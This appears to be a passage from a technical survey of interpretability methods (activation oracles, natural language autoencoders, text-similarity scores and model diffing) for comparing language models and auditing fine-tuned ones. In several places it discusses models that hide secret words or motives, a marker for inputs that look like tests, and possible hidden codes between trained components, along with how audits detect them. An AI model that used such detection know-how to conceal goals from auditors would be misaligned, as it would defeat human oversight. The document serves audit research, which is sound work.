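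An oracle could answer many questions by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and working from that alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues checked for it with facts that the text didn't contain. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a name, and asked the oracles about details such as the person's favourite food. On the open models, oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained model, so they can evidently retrieve some information that isn't in the text, though not often.

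Nothing in this training teaches an oracle to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even when it has little evidence. The question can also hint at an answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle may say yes because that is a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction.

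### The two halves of an NLA

An NLA gets no question, so it can bring up things that nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the target model, which itself stays fixed. (Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design.)

The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a special token where the vector belongs. The network normally represents each token as a list of numbers called its embedding. For the special token, it instead uses the activation, scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by a large constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets.

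The second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Its only input is the description, placed in a prompt worded as a request to summarise that description. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a vector) converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

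The verbalizer is larger than the reconstructor in the trained NLAs on kitft's *NLA Models*, a download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations come from layer 53 of 80, the verbalizer has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 47 billion.

### Training on one activation

Starting from plain copies makes training unstable, because the verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next.

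One of the texts, about the arrest of officials in sixteenth-century Korea, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the cabinet meeting that the text is about to describe, and the cut-off word, which has to become "Joseon". The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation for "Jos", and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary. Claude had only the text, not the activation, so at this stage the descriptions are educated guesses about what the activation should contain.

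The second stage trains both halves to make the round trip as accurate as possible. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the loss is

L = the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations and descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of the "Jos" activation, and the squared errors are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45 (invented numbers). Their average is 0.30. Training then makes descriptions like the second and third more likely, and descriptions like the fourth less likely. This is reinforcement learning, with a smaller error as the reward. The verbalizer needs it because it picks its words one at a time by sampling, so the error can't be traced back through them by ordinary calculus. The reconstructor doesn't have this problem. It learns by regression, with the four descriptions as inputs and the original activation as the target for each.

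Nothing in this loss requires readable English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish even as reconstruction improved. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty keeps it close to that style:

what the verbalizer maximises = reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved since the warm start, and β is the weight on this divergence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) sets β to 0.01 in its open recipe for Qwen3-8B.

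Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a logarithm of the error as the reward, which they had kept from earlier experiments on a model with a few extremely long activations. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but produced noticeably better writing at the same reconstruction quality. Choices like this affect how a description reads even when the activation is the same.

### What the reconstruction score measures

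The standard score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Take two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their mean is (0.7, 0.7), and each is at a squared distance of 0.02 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.65, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.65), each squared error is 0.005, and the FVE is 1 − 0.005/0.02 = 0.75.

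The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B reaches 0.752 on text like its training data, according to kitft's model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. As in the toy example, a score of 0.75 means the reconstructions are still about half as far from the originals as the mean is.

Squared error also gives the most weight to whatever accounts for the most variance, much as linear CKA does. In the earlier example of two models that differ in one direction, the marker for inputs that look like tests made up 4.8% of model B's variance, so describing it perfectly could add only about 0.048 to the FVE. That is a stronger signal than the 0.25% by which the marker lowered CKA, but a verbalizer could still reach an FVE of 0.8 without mentioning the marker.

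A fairly high FVE doesn't require much interpretation either. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's own early and middle layers, so a description that quotes the text lets it repeat much of the original computation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of each text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their verbalizer can't copy out the whole input, because it can write fewer than 500 tokens and the texts are longer, but the 12-token result suggests that copying a small part would be enough. Standard NLAs don't seem to rely much on quoting, though. The descriptions from Bazzani and Mossing's baseline repeated only 2.8 consecutive tokens of the text on average.

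FVE is also a poor way to rank NLAs. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models throughout training, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. FVE can also rise within a single training run while the descriptions become less informative. In Bazzani and Mossing's 500-step run, everything they tested improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when an old book was written and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem. They suggest that details useful to an auditor may give way to details that help the reconstructor more.

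### Checking for hidden codes

Because the two halves train together, they could develop a private code in which the order of the snippets or odd word choices carry information that no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions, giving the new versions to the reconstructor and measuring how far the FVE fell. If a rewrite keeps the meaning but the FVE falls sharply, the original text must have carried information beyond its meaning.

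Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictory claims to make the text coherent and cutting it to two or three sentences each lowered the FVE substantially, which is to be expected because both delete content.

This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, order or the English language. But a code based on meaning would survive all three rewrites. For example, if the verbalizer always mentioned a particular king when the text was about Korean history in general, a French translation would still name the king, and the reconstructor could still use the name.

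### The cost of training and use

Oracles take little compute to train. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The reinforcement learning stage of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That figure for chip-hours excludes the warm start.

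Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Comparing two models on 300 prompts, with one activation per prompt, means generating about 300,000 tokens, whereas CKA requires no generated text. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

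Bazzani and Mossing tried to save money by averaging the activations over a stretch of up to 256 tokens and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. In models with a secret word, the word showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted it. When a model had made up a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging helped until the stretch was longer than the passage.

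### What else enters the text

A verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can fill gaps with likely text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists language-model priors among the possible causes of details that the activation doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes, and that no one can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence.

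When two models each have their own verbalizer, differences between their descriptions may come from the verbalizers rather than the models. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model organism, they initialized the verbalizer from the organism's weights, which already contained traces of the documents used to give the organism its hidden motive. Using one verbalizer for both models avoids this problem, but that verbalizer then has to work on activations from a model it wasn't trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this works well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study it carefully.

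The style comes largely from the warm start. Claude is prompted to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this wording is deliberately leading and introduces unknown biases. Claude must also describe the end of the text in the last item. Neuronpedia noticed that the released NLAs write three paragraphs, the last about the token itself. Two descriptions can therefore share a layout and a lot of phrasing even if the activations have little in common.

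Later training can change how specific the text is. Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. For a text about Korean classes at Cornell, their ordinary NLA had named two wrong universities, while the penalised one produced "likely university setting". The second description is less likely to be false, but it would fit many other texts. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase reduced false claims with much less of this vagueness.

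An NLA usually describes a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so it can miss information at other depths. Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six of their secret-word models, it revealed the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a version that takes in activations from 28 layers at once, and it was better at finding both the secret words and concepts that they had inserted at layer 12.

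The length limit was under 500 tokens for the Claude NLAs and 150 tokens for Bazzani and Mossing's. Under a shorter limit, training favours the details that help the reconstructor most per word, so a short description may omit a small difference between two models that a longer description would have included.

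## From two descriptions to a similarity score

Once a describer has put two models' activations into words, a researcher still needs a number for how alike the texts are. Both models process the same inputs, and the describer writes one text per input for each model. A text-embedding model then turns every description into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the embedding of A's description for input i and that of B's description for input j. With three inputs and invented values, the results might be:

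| | B: interest rates | B: soup recipe | B: Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interest rates | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| A: soup recipe | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| A: Python code | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The matched pairs on the diagonal average 0.83. That looks high, but the mismatched pairs average 0.56, even though soup has nothing to do with Python. Descriptions from one describer share a layout and stock phrases, which raises every number in the table. The researcher therefore subtracts the mismatched average:

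text similarity = average of s(i, i) − average of s(i, j) over all i ≠ j

The score here is 0.83 − 0.56 = 0.27. A score near 0 means that A's description of an input is no closer to B's description of the same input than to B's descriptions of other inputs. Shuffling the rows before computing CKA serves the same purpose.

Two identical models won't score 1. If two descriptions of the same activation have an average similarity of 0.90, the highest score one can expect here is 0.90 − 0.56 = 0.34, and 0.27 is about 79% of that. The score also depends on the prompts. If they were all about central banks, the mismatched average would rise and the score would fall, with no change in either model. With varied prompts, descriptions that get only the broad topic right are enough to make matched pairs more similar than mismatched ones. A stricter baseline would use mismatched pairs on closely related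 subjects.

A language model can also rate how similar two descriptions are. This takes more computation, since 300 inputs give 89,700 mismatched pairs to sample from, while the embedding method needs only 600 embeddings. The ratings also depend on the instructions, so an average rating of 6 means little by itself. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. Its ratings bunched at the low end until they told it to use the middle of the scale. The ratings from before and after this change still correlated at 0.923, so the instructions affected the level of the scores much more than their order.

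### Matching labels and counting claims

Text similarity compares descriptions of activations input by input, but researchers can also compare the labels of two models' units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes two ways. The first gives each neuron the closest label from a fixed list, or none if nothing is close enough, and counts the neurons under each label in each model. The second finds the most similar neuron in the second model for each neuron in the first and averages those similarities. The method can also subtract the similarity to a "null" embedding, such as that of an empty caption template, to reduce the effect of shared background.

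The best-match average depends on which network's neurons are matched to the other's. Every neuron in a small network may have a close match in a large one, while many of the large network's neurons have none in the small one. A larger network also has more neurons that could match well by chance.

For fine-tuned models, label matching has a bigger weakness, because a label doesn't show when a unit is active. If fine-tuning makes a "deception" feature fire on ordinary customer questions, every label in the model may still stay the same. Shone and Dunlap's finding that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions suggests that this could be common. Describing activations on customer questions might reveal the change.

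Similar units do seem to get similar labels. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to check that SAEs learn the same features across training runs, pairs the features of two independently trained SAEs by the cosine similarity of their directions. A language model then rates how alike the paired features' text explanations are, from 1 to 10. The ratings correlate strongly with the cosine similarities. The explanations are mostly unrelated in meaning for the least similar pairs and nearly identical for the most similar. However, the paper uses the explanations only to check pairs already chosen by cosine similarity.

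A third approach is to count how many of each model's descriptions contain a particular claim, such as "this looks like a test". *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example with twelve Taboo model organisms, made by training four base models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Descriptions from verbalizers trained only on the base models contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

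The three organisms from each base model received the same chat template and user message, but their descriptions mentioned three different words. A describer that only reconstructed the input would have produced the same description each time. A possible baseline for the count is how often descriptions of the "moon" model mention ships or snow.

### Scoring the test marker

Models A and B from the earlier example are identical except that B has an extra direction, the marker, for inputs that look like tests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs look like tests, and that the describer mentions testing in 60% of its descriptions when the marker is on and, by mistake, in 4% of its other descriptions. These rates are invented.

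| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions on the 100 inputs that look like tests | 4 | 60 |
| Mentions on the other 900 inputs | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 40 | 96 |

Counting makes the difference clear, because B gets 2.4 times as many mentions. A researcher who knows the two error rates can also use the counts to work out how often the marker is on. Dividing the extra 5.6 percentage points by the 56-point gap between 60% and 4% gives 10%.

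Suppose each mention lowers the similarity of a matched pair by 0.2. The 56 extra mentions then lower the matched average by 56 × 0.2 / 1,000, or about 0.011. The true figure is slightly smaller because A's description will sometimes mention testing too. Averaging hides the marker in text much as it did in CKA, which was 0.9975 for this pair.

Subtracting the mismatched average makes a remark about testing even harder to detect, because the remark also makes B's description less similar to A's descriptions of other inputs. If it lowers every similarity by the same proportion, and the matched and mismatched averages start at 0.83 and 0.56, the mismatched average falls by about 0.0076 and the final score by only 0.004. If B's descriptions mention something on every input and the mention lowers every similarity by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect completely. This happens whether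 the mention comes from a habit of the describer or from a real change that affects all of a model's activations, such as a new persona. The researcher should therefore report both averages and compare them with the values from describing A twice.

A small drop is easier to detect with more inputs. If the similarity of matched pairs has a standard deviation of 0.1 across inputs, a drop of 0.011, measured against a second set of descriptions of A, is about 2.5 standard errors with 1,000 inputs. The difference in counts is about 5. With 300 inputs, these fall to 1.4 and 2.7.

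Counting works this well only if someone thinks to count mentions of testing. A researcher who checks 1,000 claims on 300 inputs should expect about six differences of 2.7 standard errors or more by chance. With 1,000 inputs, a difference of 5 standard errors would still stand out. Prompts chosen to look like tests would help both methods. On those prompts alone, the matched average would fall by about 0.11, ten times as much as before.

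Comparing counts can also miss differences that comparing pairs of descriptions would show. For example, two models could each produce 96 mentions per 1,000 inputs, but on different inputs.

### When a geometric map comes first

Using the same describer for both models prevents differences between describers from affecting the score. But models from different families have activations with different widths and axes, so the activations need to be converted before one describer can interpret both.

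*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) combines a shared describer with an adapter for each model and layer. The adapter is a small network that converts an activation into a sequence of artificial tokens that the describer can process. The method works about as well across model families as within one. The researchers used it to answer questions about short texts from Qwen3-4B's activations, then scored the answers for similarity in meaning to reference answers. The answers scored 0.344 when the researchers trained the whole system on Qwen, and 0.347 when they trained the describer on a Llama model and only a new adapter for Qwen.

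This is convenient for describing many models, but risky for comparing them. The first stage trains each adapter so that the describer reproduces the input text. That text is the same for every model, so training pushes the adapters of two models towards the same output for the same input. Differences in how the models process the text don't help with this task, so training doesn't reward the adapters for preserving them.

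A small experiment in 2026 used a simpler conversion. The researcher chose 45 SAE features from layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, covering varied subjects such as war, music, cooking and medicine. The released verbalizer for Qwen described each feature from its direction. The researcher then mapped the same directions into the activation space of Gemma 3 27B at layer 41, and Gemma's verbalizer described the mapped directions.

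The researcher fitted the linear map by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, using the two models' average activations on Wikipedia sentences. On held-out sentences, the mapped Qwen activations had a cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's real ones. There is no score for mismatched pairs to compare this with, and activations from one layer often have a large component in common, so the figure may overstate the map's precision.

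For each feature, the researcher took the similarity between the Gemma and Qwen descriptions and subtracted a baseline, the Gemma description's average similarity to the Qwen descriptions of the other 44 features. The average difference, or lift, was 0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.118 to 0.207). It rose to 0.209 (0.161 to 0.257) when the researcher mixed each mapped direction with an average Gemma activation to make it more like the verbalizer's training inputs. Without the mixing, Gemma's verbalizer often described the last token as "e.g.", regardless of the feature.

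The lift shows that the broad subject of many features survived the conversion, but not that the details did. The test is lenient because the subjects are so varied. For example, a Qwen feature for food and recipes became one about preparing mushrooms, but a description of mushrooms will still resemble one of recipes far more than one of war.

The experiment also doesn't show that Gemma has a food feature of its own. Both descriptions began with a direction found in Qwen, and the geometric map had already established a correspondence between the models before either verbalizer generated a description. The text similarities also depended on the kind of map, and were clearly lower with one based on Procrustes alignment.

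Earlier work on images followed the same order of steps. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear map from the activations of ordinary image networks to those of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one shared space. They took the direction that each of three networks used to recognise a class, such as a kind of animal, mapped it into CLIP's space and had a language model write a caption for it. People judged that the caption described the class in over 92% of cases. This is good evidence that a linear map preserves meaning at the level of object classes, which is also the level that words describe best.

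### How well text similarity tracks other kinds

None of this shows that two activations with similar descriptions are similar in other ways. The closest evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have compared text similarity with people's judgments and with the activity of biological neurons.

In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) used six sets of 120 photographs of things such as animals and furniture. People had already rated how similar the pictures were. The researchers collected about 15 written descriptions of each picture and tried to predict the ratings from these descriptions, from short labels such as "red onion", and from a vision network. The table gives the share of variance in the human ratings that each method explained, averaged over the six sets.

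| What the prediction used | Embeddings as they came | Reweighted, tested on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Short labels | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Free descriptions | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Labels and descriptions together | – | 0.66 |
| Vision network | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The middle column is a warning about cosine similarity. Just checking whether two pictures had identical labels explained 0.31 of the variance, more than the embeddings of full descriptions did. The descriptions became useful only after the researchers gave each position in the embedding its own weight, fitted to human ratings:

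similarity = Σ wₖ × uₖ × vₖ

where u and v are the two embeddings and the weights w are the same for all pairs. BERT, which they used for the descriptions, is an old model, and newer embedding models should do better without adjustment. The general problem remains, though. An embedding covers everything about a text, and someone has to decide which parts should count. Researchers comparing neural networks have no human ratings to fit the weights to. They could perhaps fit them to pairs of model organisms with known differences, but the weights might then suit only differences of that kind.

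In a larger study, *Words are all you need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) tested 611 pretrained networks on images, audio and video. In all three media, similarities based on human captions and tags matched people's judgments better than those based on the networks' activations. Combining text and activations matched people's judgments best, though still not as well as those judgments matched one another. This suggests that text and activations each capture something the other misses. Captions from the automatic captioning systems of the time did poorly.

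These results are biased towards text in one respect, because people both wrote the descriptions and judged the similarities, and people tend to have words for the differences they care about. This doesn't apply to a neural network, whose activations may not be organised around differences that English has words for.

Averaging can also make agreement look better than it is. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) had 63 people arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and separately arrange one-sentence captions of those photographs in the same way. When the distances were averaged over all participants, those for photographs and captions correlated at 0.781. The correlation between one person's photograph distances and another person's caption distances averaged 0.161.

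Some of that gap is noise from individual arrangements, and some may be real differences between people. Averaging across people removes both. Comparing two models is like comparing two individuals, in that someone can average repeated descriptions to reduce noise but has no group of people to average across. The averaged arrangements did contain real information, since those based on captions predicted brain activity in eight other people viewing the photographs almost as well as those based on the photographs themselves (peak correlations of 0.353 for captions and 0.363 for photographs).

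Text does worse on neurons, which are a harder test. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues studied 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area of the monkey brain, and 205 in V4, a later one. They used networks trained to predict each neuron's responses, so they could test 1.2 million photographs without showing them to a monkey. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs predicted to excite it most, had Gemini 3.0 Pro caption each one in detail, and then had it summarise what the neuron responds to.

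They then applied RSA to pairs of neurons instead of pairs of inputs, comparing neural activity with embeddings of the photographs or texts.

| What the embeddings represent | Match with neural activity in V4 | Match with neural activity in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Detailed captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Short summary of the neuron | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| New images generated from the summary | 0.43 | 0.34 |

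All these values are far above chance, since 95% of random permutations gave 0.032 or less. But the photographs match neural activity better than any of the texts do, and in V1 most of the match is lost when the short summary replaces the photographs. V1 neurons respond to things like the exact angle of an edge, which English has few words for.

In the last row, the images generated from the summary match neural activity better than the summary's own embedding does, even though they contain no further information about the neuron. So part of the loss came from the text embedding, which did not capture all the information in the words. The image generator may also have added plausible details learned in training. Lad and colleagues warn that all their tools were trained on similar photographs, which may make the tools' outputs agree for reasons unrelated to the monkey's neural activity.

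The summaries described single neurons well. After adjusting the position, size and angle of the generated images, the researchers could drive 96.1% of neurons in each area above the 95th percentile of their responses to ordinary photographs. Under 9% of neurons reached that level with random photographs adjusted in the same way. In V1, however, similarities between summaries were a poor guide to similarities between neurons, so a describer that passes tests on single activations can still be a poor basis for a similarity score.

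Wording alone can also affect measured similarity. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) had Qwen3-32B continue image captions, then measured how much the nearest neighbours of its activations overlapped with those of a vision network's. The overlap rose when the model was told to "see" the caption and fell when it was told to "hear" it. Rewriting the continuations in neutral language, with the events unchanged, also lowered the overlap. Adding random visual words to the captions didn't raise it, so the details had to fit the scene. If the model that embeds descriptions is similarly sensitive, the similarity score for the same two models will depend on whether the describer was told to focus on tone or on facts.

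A high overall score doesn't show where two systems agree. When Sanders and colleagues identified the rock properties behind GPT-4o's ratings, they found a correlation with people of 0.93 for how light or dark a rock was, but only 0.32 for how red or green it was. Adding two more dimensions raised the colour correlation to 0.80, so the information was present but spread across several dimensions. They argue that a single correlation can understate agreement when two systems use the same properties but weight them differently. Scoring descriptions separately for topic, tone and apparent purpose would reduce this problem, much as counting claims does.

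### When two models share a concept

Suppose one model has a direction for dogs and another for cats. A second model has one direction for pets, which is the sum of the first model's two, and another that is positive for dogs and negative for cats. We can calculate each model's activations exactly from the other's, but no direction in one model matches a direction in the other, so it is unclear whether they share the concept of a dog.

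Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish the two possible answers as translation and concept consistency. Translation means one model's activations can be rebuilt from the other's through their features, while concept consistency means the features themselves match one to one. The pair above has perfect translation and no concept consistency. Labels would show the mismatch, because "pet" is not "dog". Descriptions of whole activations probably wouldn't, since a describer could write "a dog" for both models.

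They tested whether one property brings the other with it, using SAEs for three image networks. For translation, they encoded an image with one network's SAE, decoded it with another's and checked how well the result worked in place of the second network's real activation. For concept consistency, they trained classifiers on a few of one network's features and applied them unchanged to the same-numbered features of another. Higher scores are better:

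| What they trained the SAEs for, besides reconstruction | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Training for either property did little to improve the other. In theory, the two properties should occur together if no two combinations of features produce the same activation, but an SAE has more features than an activation has dimensions, so different combinations can produce the same activation. The Qwen-to-Gemma experiment tested something close to translation, so its lifts are weak evidence that the two models have matching features.

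They also trained the SAEs so that two networks had the same overall distribution of features, without matching them image by image. Concept consistency was again 0.000. Counting claims also misses differences on individual images when the totals agree, which is a reason to use paired descriptions as well.

Dhimoila and colleagues checked their scores against human perception in 2,063 trials with eight coworkers and relatives. Participants saw the images that most activated a feature in one network, then chose which of two other sets of images was more similar. One set came from the supposedly matching feature in another network and the other from a random feature. Participants chose the matching feature in 51.7% of trials when the SAEs had not been trained for alignment, which is close to guessing. They chose it in 58.6% of trials for features that the benchmark rated as poorly aligned and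 66.5% for those it rated as well aligned, so the ratings reflect some similarity that people can see. But even for the well-aligned features, participants failed to pick the supposed match in a third of trials, and a label written from the same images may be no more reliable.

Two models can share concepts but use them differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models carry out a task by the same method, without describing the method. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check how often a model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. The score is 0 if they always do, and 1 if they do only half the time, which means the models are indistinguishable.

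In one test, six kinds of small transformer checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four kinds sorted the list first and two looked for duplicates, and all were at least 96% accurate. Similarity scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting models and 0.01 between them and the models that looked for duplicates. In a test with real language models, GPT-2 and Pythia completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that the two families do this with different internal components. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The method requires a specific task and prior knowledge of which components matter for it, so it can't be used to find unknown differences. But it can distinguish models whose descriptions might be identical, since "the next word is probably Mary"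 would be true of both GPT-2 and Pythia.

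## Describing what fine-tuning changed

When programmers update software, reviewers usually read only the diff, a list of the lines that changed. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks by finding out what changed inside a model during further training. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the proposal to an OpenAI team in 2018. The team hoped auditors could review a new model by looking at how it differs from one already in use.

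A geometric score is a poor way to find out what fine-tuning changed. In the test marker example, CKA showed that something had changed but not what. A text description can identify the change, which is its main advantage over a score for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

### Two descriptions or one difference

A researcher can describe the activation before fine-tuning and the activation after it, then compare the two texts. The alternative is to run the same input through both models, subtract one activation from the other and describe the result:

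Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The first method easily misses a small change, because both activations mostly encode the input. Suppose a prompt looks like a test, and model A's activation for it is (10, 10, 0) while model B's is (10, 10, 3.2), where the third coordinate is the marker. An NLA scales activations to a fixed length before describing them. At length 1, B's activation becomes (0.69, 0.69, 0.22). The marker is the smallest component, so a verbalizer that can write only a few snippets will probably describe the other two. The difference between the two activations is (0, 0, 3.2), which scales to (0, 0, 1), so the marker is the only thing to describe.

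The scaling removes information about how large the change was. A difference a hundred times smaller would also become (0, 0, 1) and get the same kind of description. Even two copies of a model that differed only by rounding errors would produce a full-length vector, and the verbalizer would write something about it. The researcher therefore has to report the size of the difference alongside the text.

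The verbalizer may also be unable to handle such a vector. It learned from whole activations, which share a large component. Subtraction removes that component, so the difference is unlike anything in the training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Do descriptions follow the arithmetic?

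Their first test uses one model at a time and is based on an old observation about word embeddings, that king − man + woman is close to queen. They ran single words through each model, added and subtracted the activations in the same way, and had the verbalizer describe the result. If descriptions follow the arithmetic, the description for king − man + woman should mention "queen". They did this for 30,176 combinations of words from 14 categories, such as currencies, capitals and past tenses. The ranges below are across the four models.

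| Word in the example | Role | Descriptions that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| man | subtracted | almost none |
| king | added | 27–34% |
| woman | added | 45–78% |
| queen | target | 80–87% |

"Man" and "king" are closely related words, but the subtracted one almost disappeared from the text, so the verbalizer's output depended on the sign of each term.

A description of "Baghdad" may mention Iraq through simple association, without any arithmetic. To control for this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked only at combinations where descriptions of the third word by itself never mentioned the target. The combined activation still produced the target 77% to 82% of the time. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the target more often than usual, in 91% to 95% of cases.

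This is good evidence that subtraction works for single words, but the result depends heavily on which token the activation comes from. The figures come from the activation at the word itself. At the next token, which opens the assistant's turn, the target appeared in 54% to 93% of descriptions, and one token later it appeared in fewer than 2%. Fine-tuning may also change a model in ways that can't be described in a single word.

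### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model

Describing a difference between models also means giving the NLA information from a model it wasn't trained on. Training a new NLA for every fine-tuned version would be expensive, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well the existing ones rebuild activations from fine-tuned models. They compared this with how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

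activation shift = ‖h(fine-tuned) − h(original)‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the usual spread of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning did not move the activation, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically are from their mean. The table gives the median shift and the mean change in FVE across 20 Taboo organisms for each model.

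| Model | Neutral prompts: shift | Neutral prompts: change in FVE | Taboo prompts: shift | Taboo prompts: change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.088 | +0.091 | 0.300 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | +0.045 | 0.263 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | +0.048 | 0.516 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | −0.075 | 0.720 | −0.309 |

Only Llama's NLA got much worse. Llama's activations moved furthest, and its NLA also lost more FVE for the same amount of movement. But this NLA started with a higher FVE than those of the smaller models, so even the worst Llama organisms ended up comparable to the original Qwen. Three emergently misaligned versions of Qwen and one with a chattier style showed no significant change.

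By contrast, the original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder. That model's developers took the Qwen2.5 base model, trained it on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, heavy in code, and then taught it to follow instructions again. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the activation shift as a check before reusing an NLA on a new version of a model, since this takes little compute.

The steady FVE in the table shows that the NLAs still work on lightly fine-tuned models, but their descriptions might not mention what fine-tuning changed. On neutral prompts, the shift is about 0.1 for three of the four models, so a reconstruction that exactly matched the original model's activation, and therefore missed the change, would still have an FVE of about 0.9.

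### Naming a secret word

The Taboo organisms allow a direct test of that because each has one secret word to find. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave every organism and its original model 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse. They described the difference at each token position four times and counted a success if any of the four descriptions contained the word.

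The best positions came before the user's prompt. For Qwen and Llama, they were the tokens that mark out the system message, and for Gemma 3 27B, the tokens that mark out the user's turn. For Gemma 3 12B, the weakest of the four, the best position was the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant." A language model's activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the difference at these positions is the same whatever the user asks. An auditor can therefore examine it without finding the right question or having the fine-tuned model generate any text.

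The drawback is that each of these positions gives only one vector per organism, however many prompts the auditor tries. As a result, the descriptions named the word for almost every prompt or for none. A word that was missing at one position usually appeared at another, so it helps to check several. Positions inside the user's prompt did worse on average, mostly below 30%, but had fewer complete failures.

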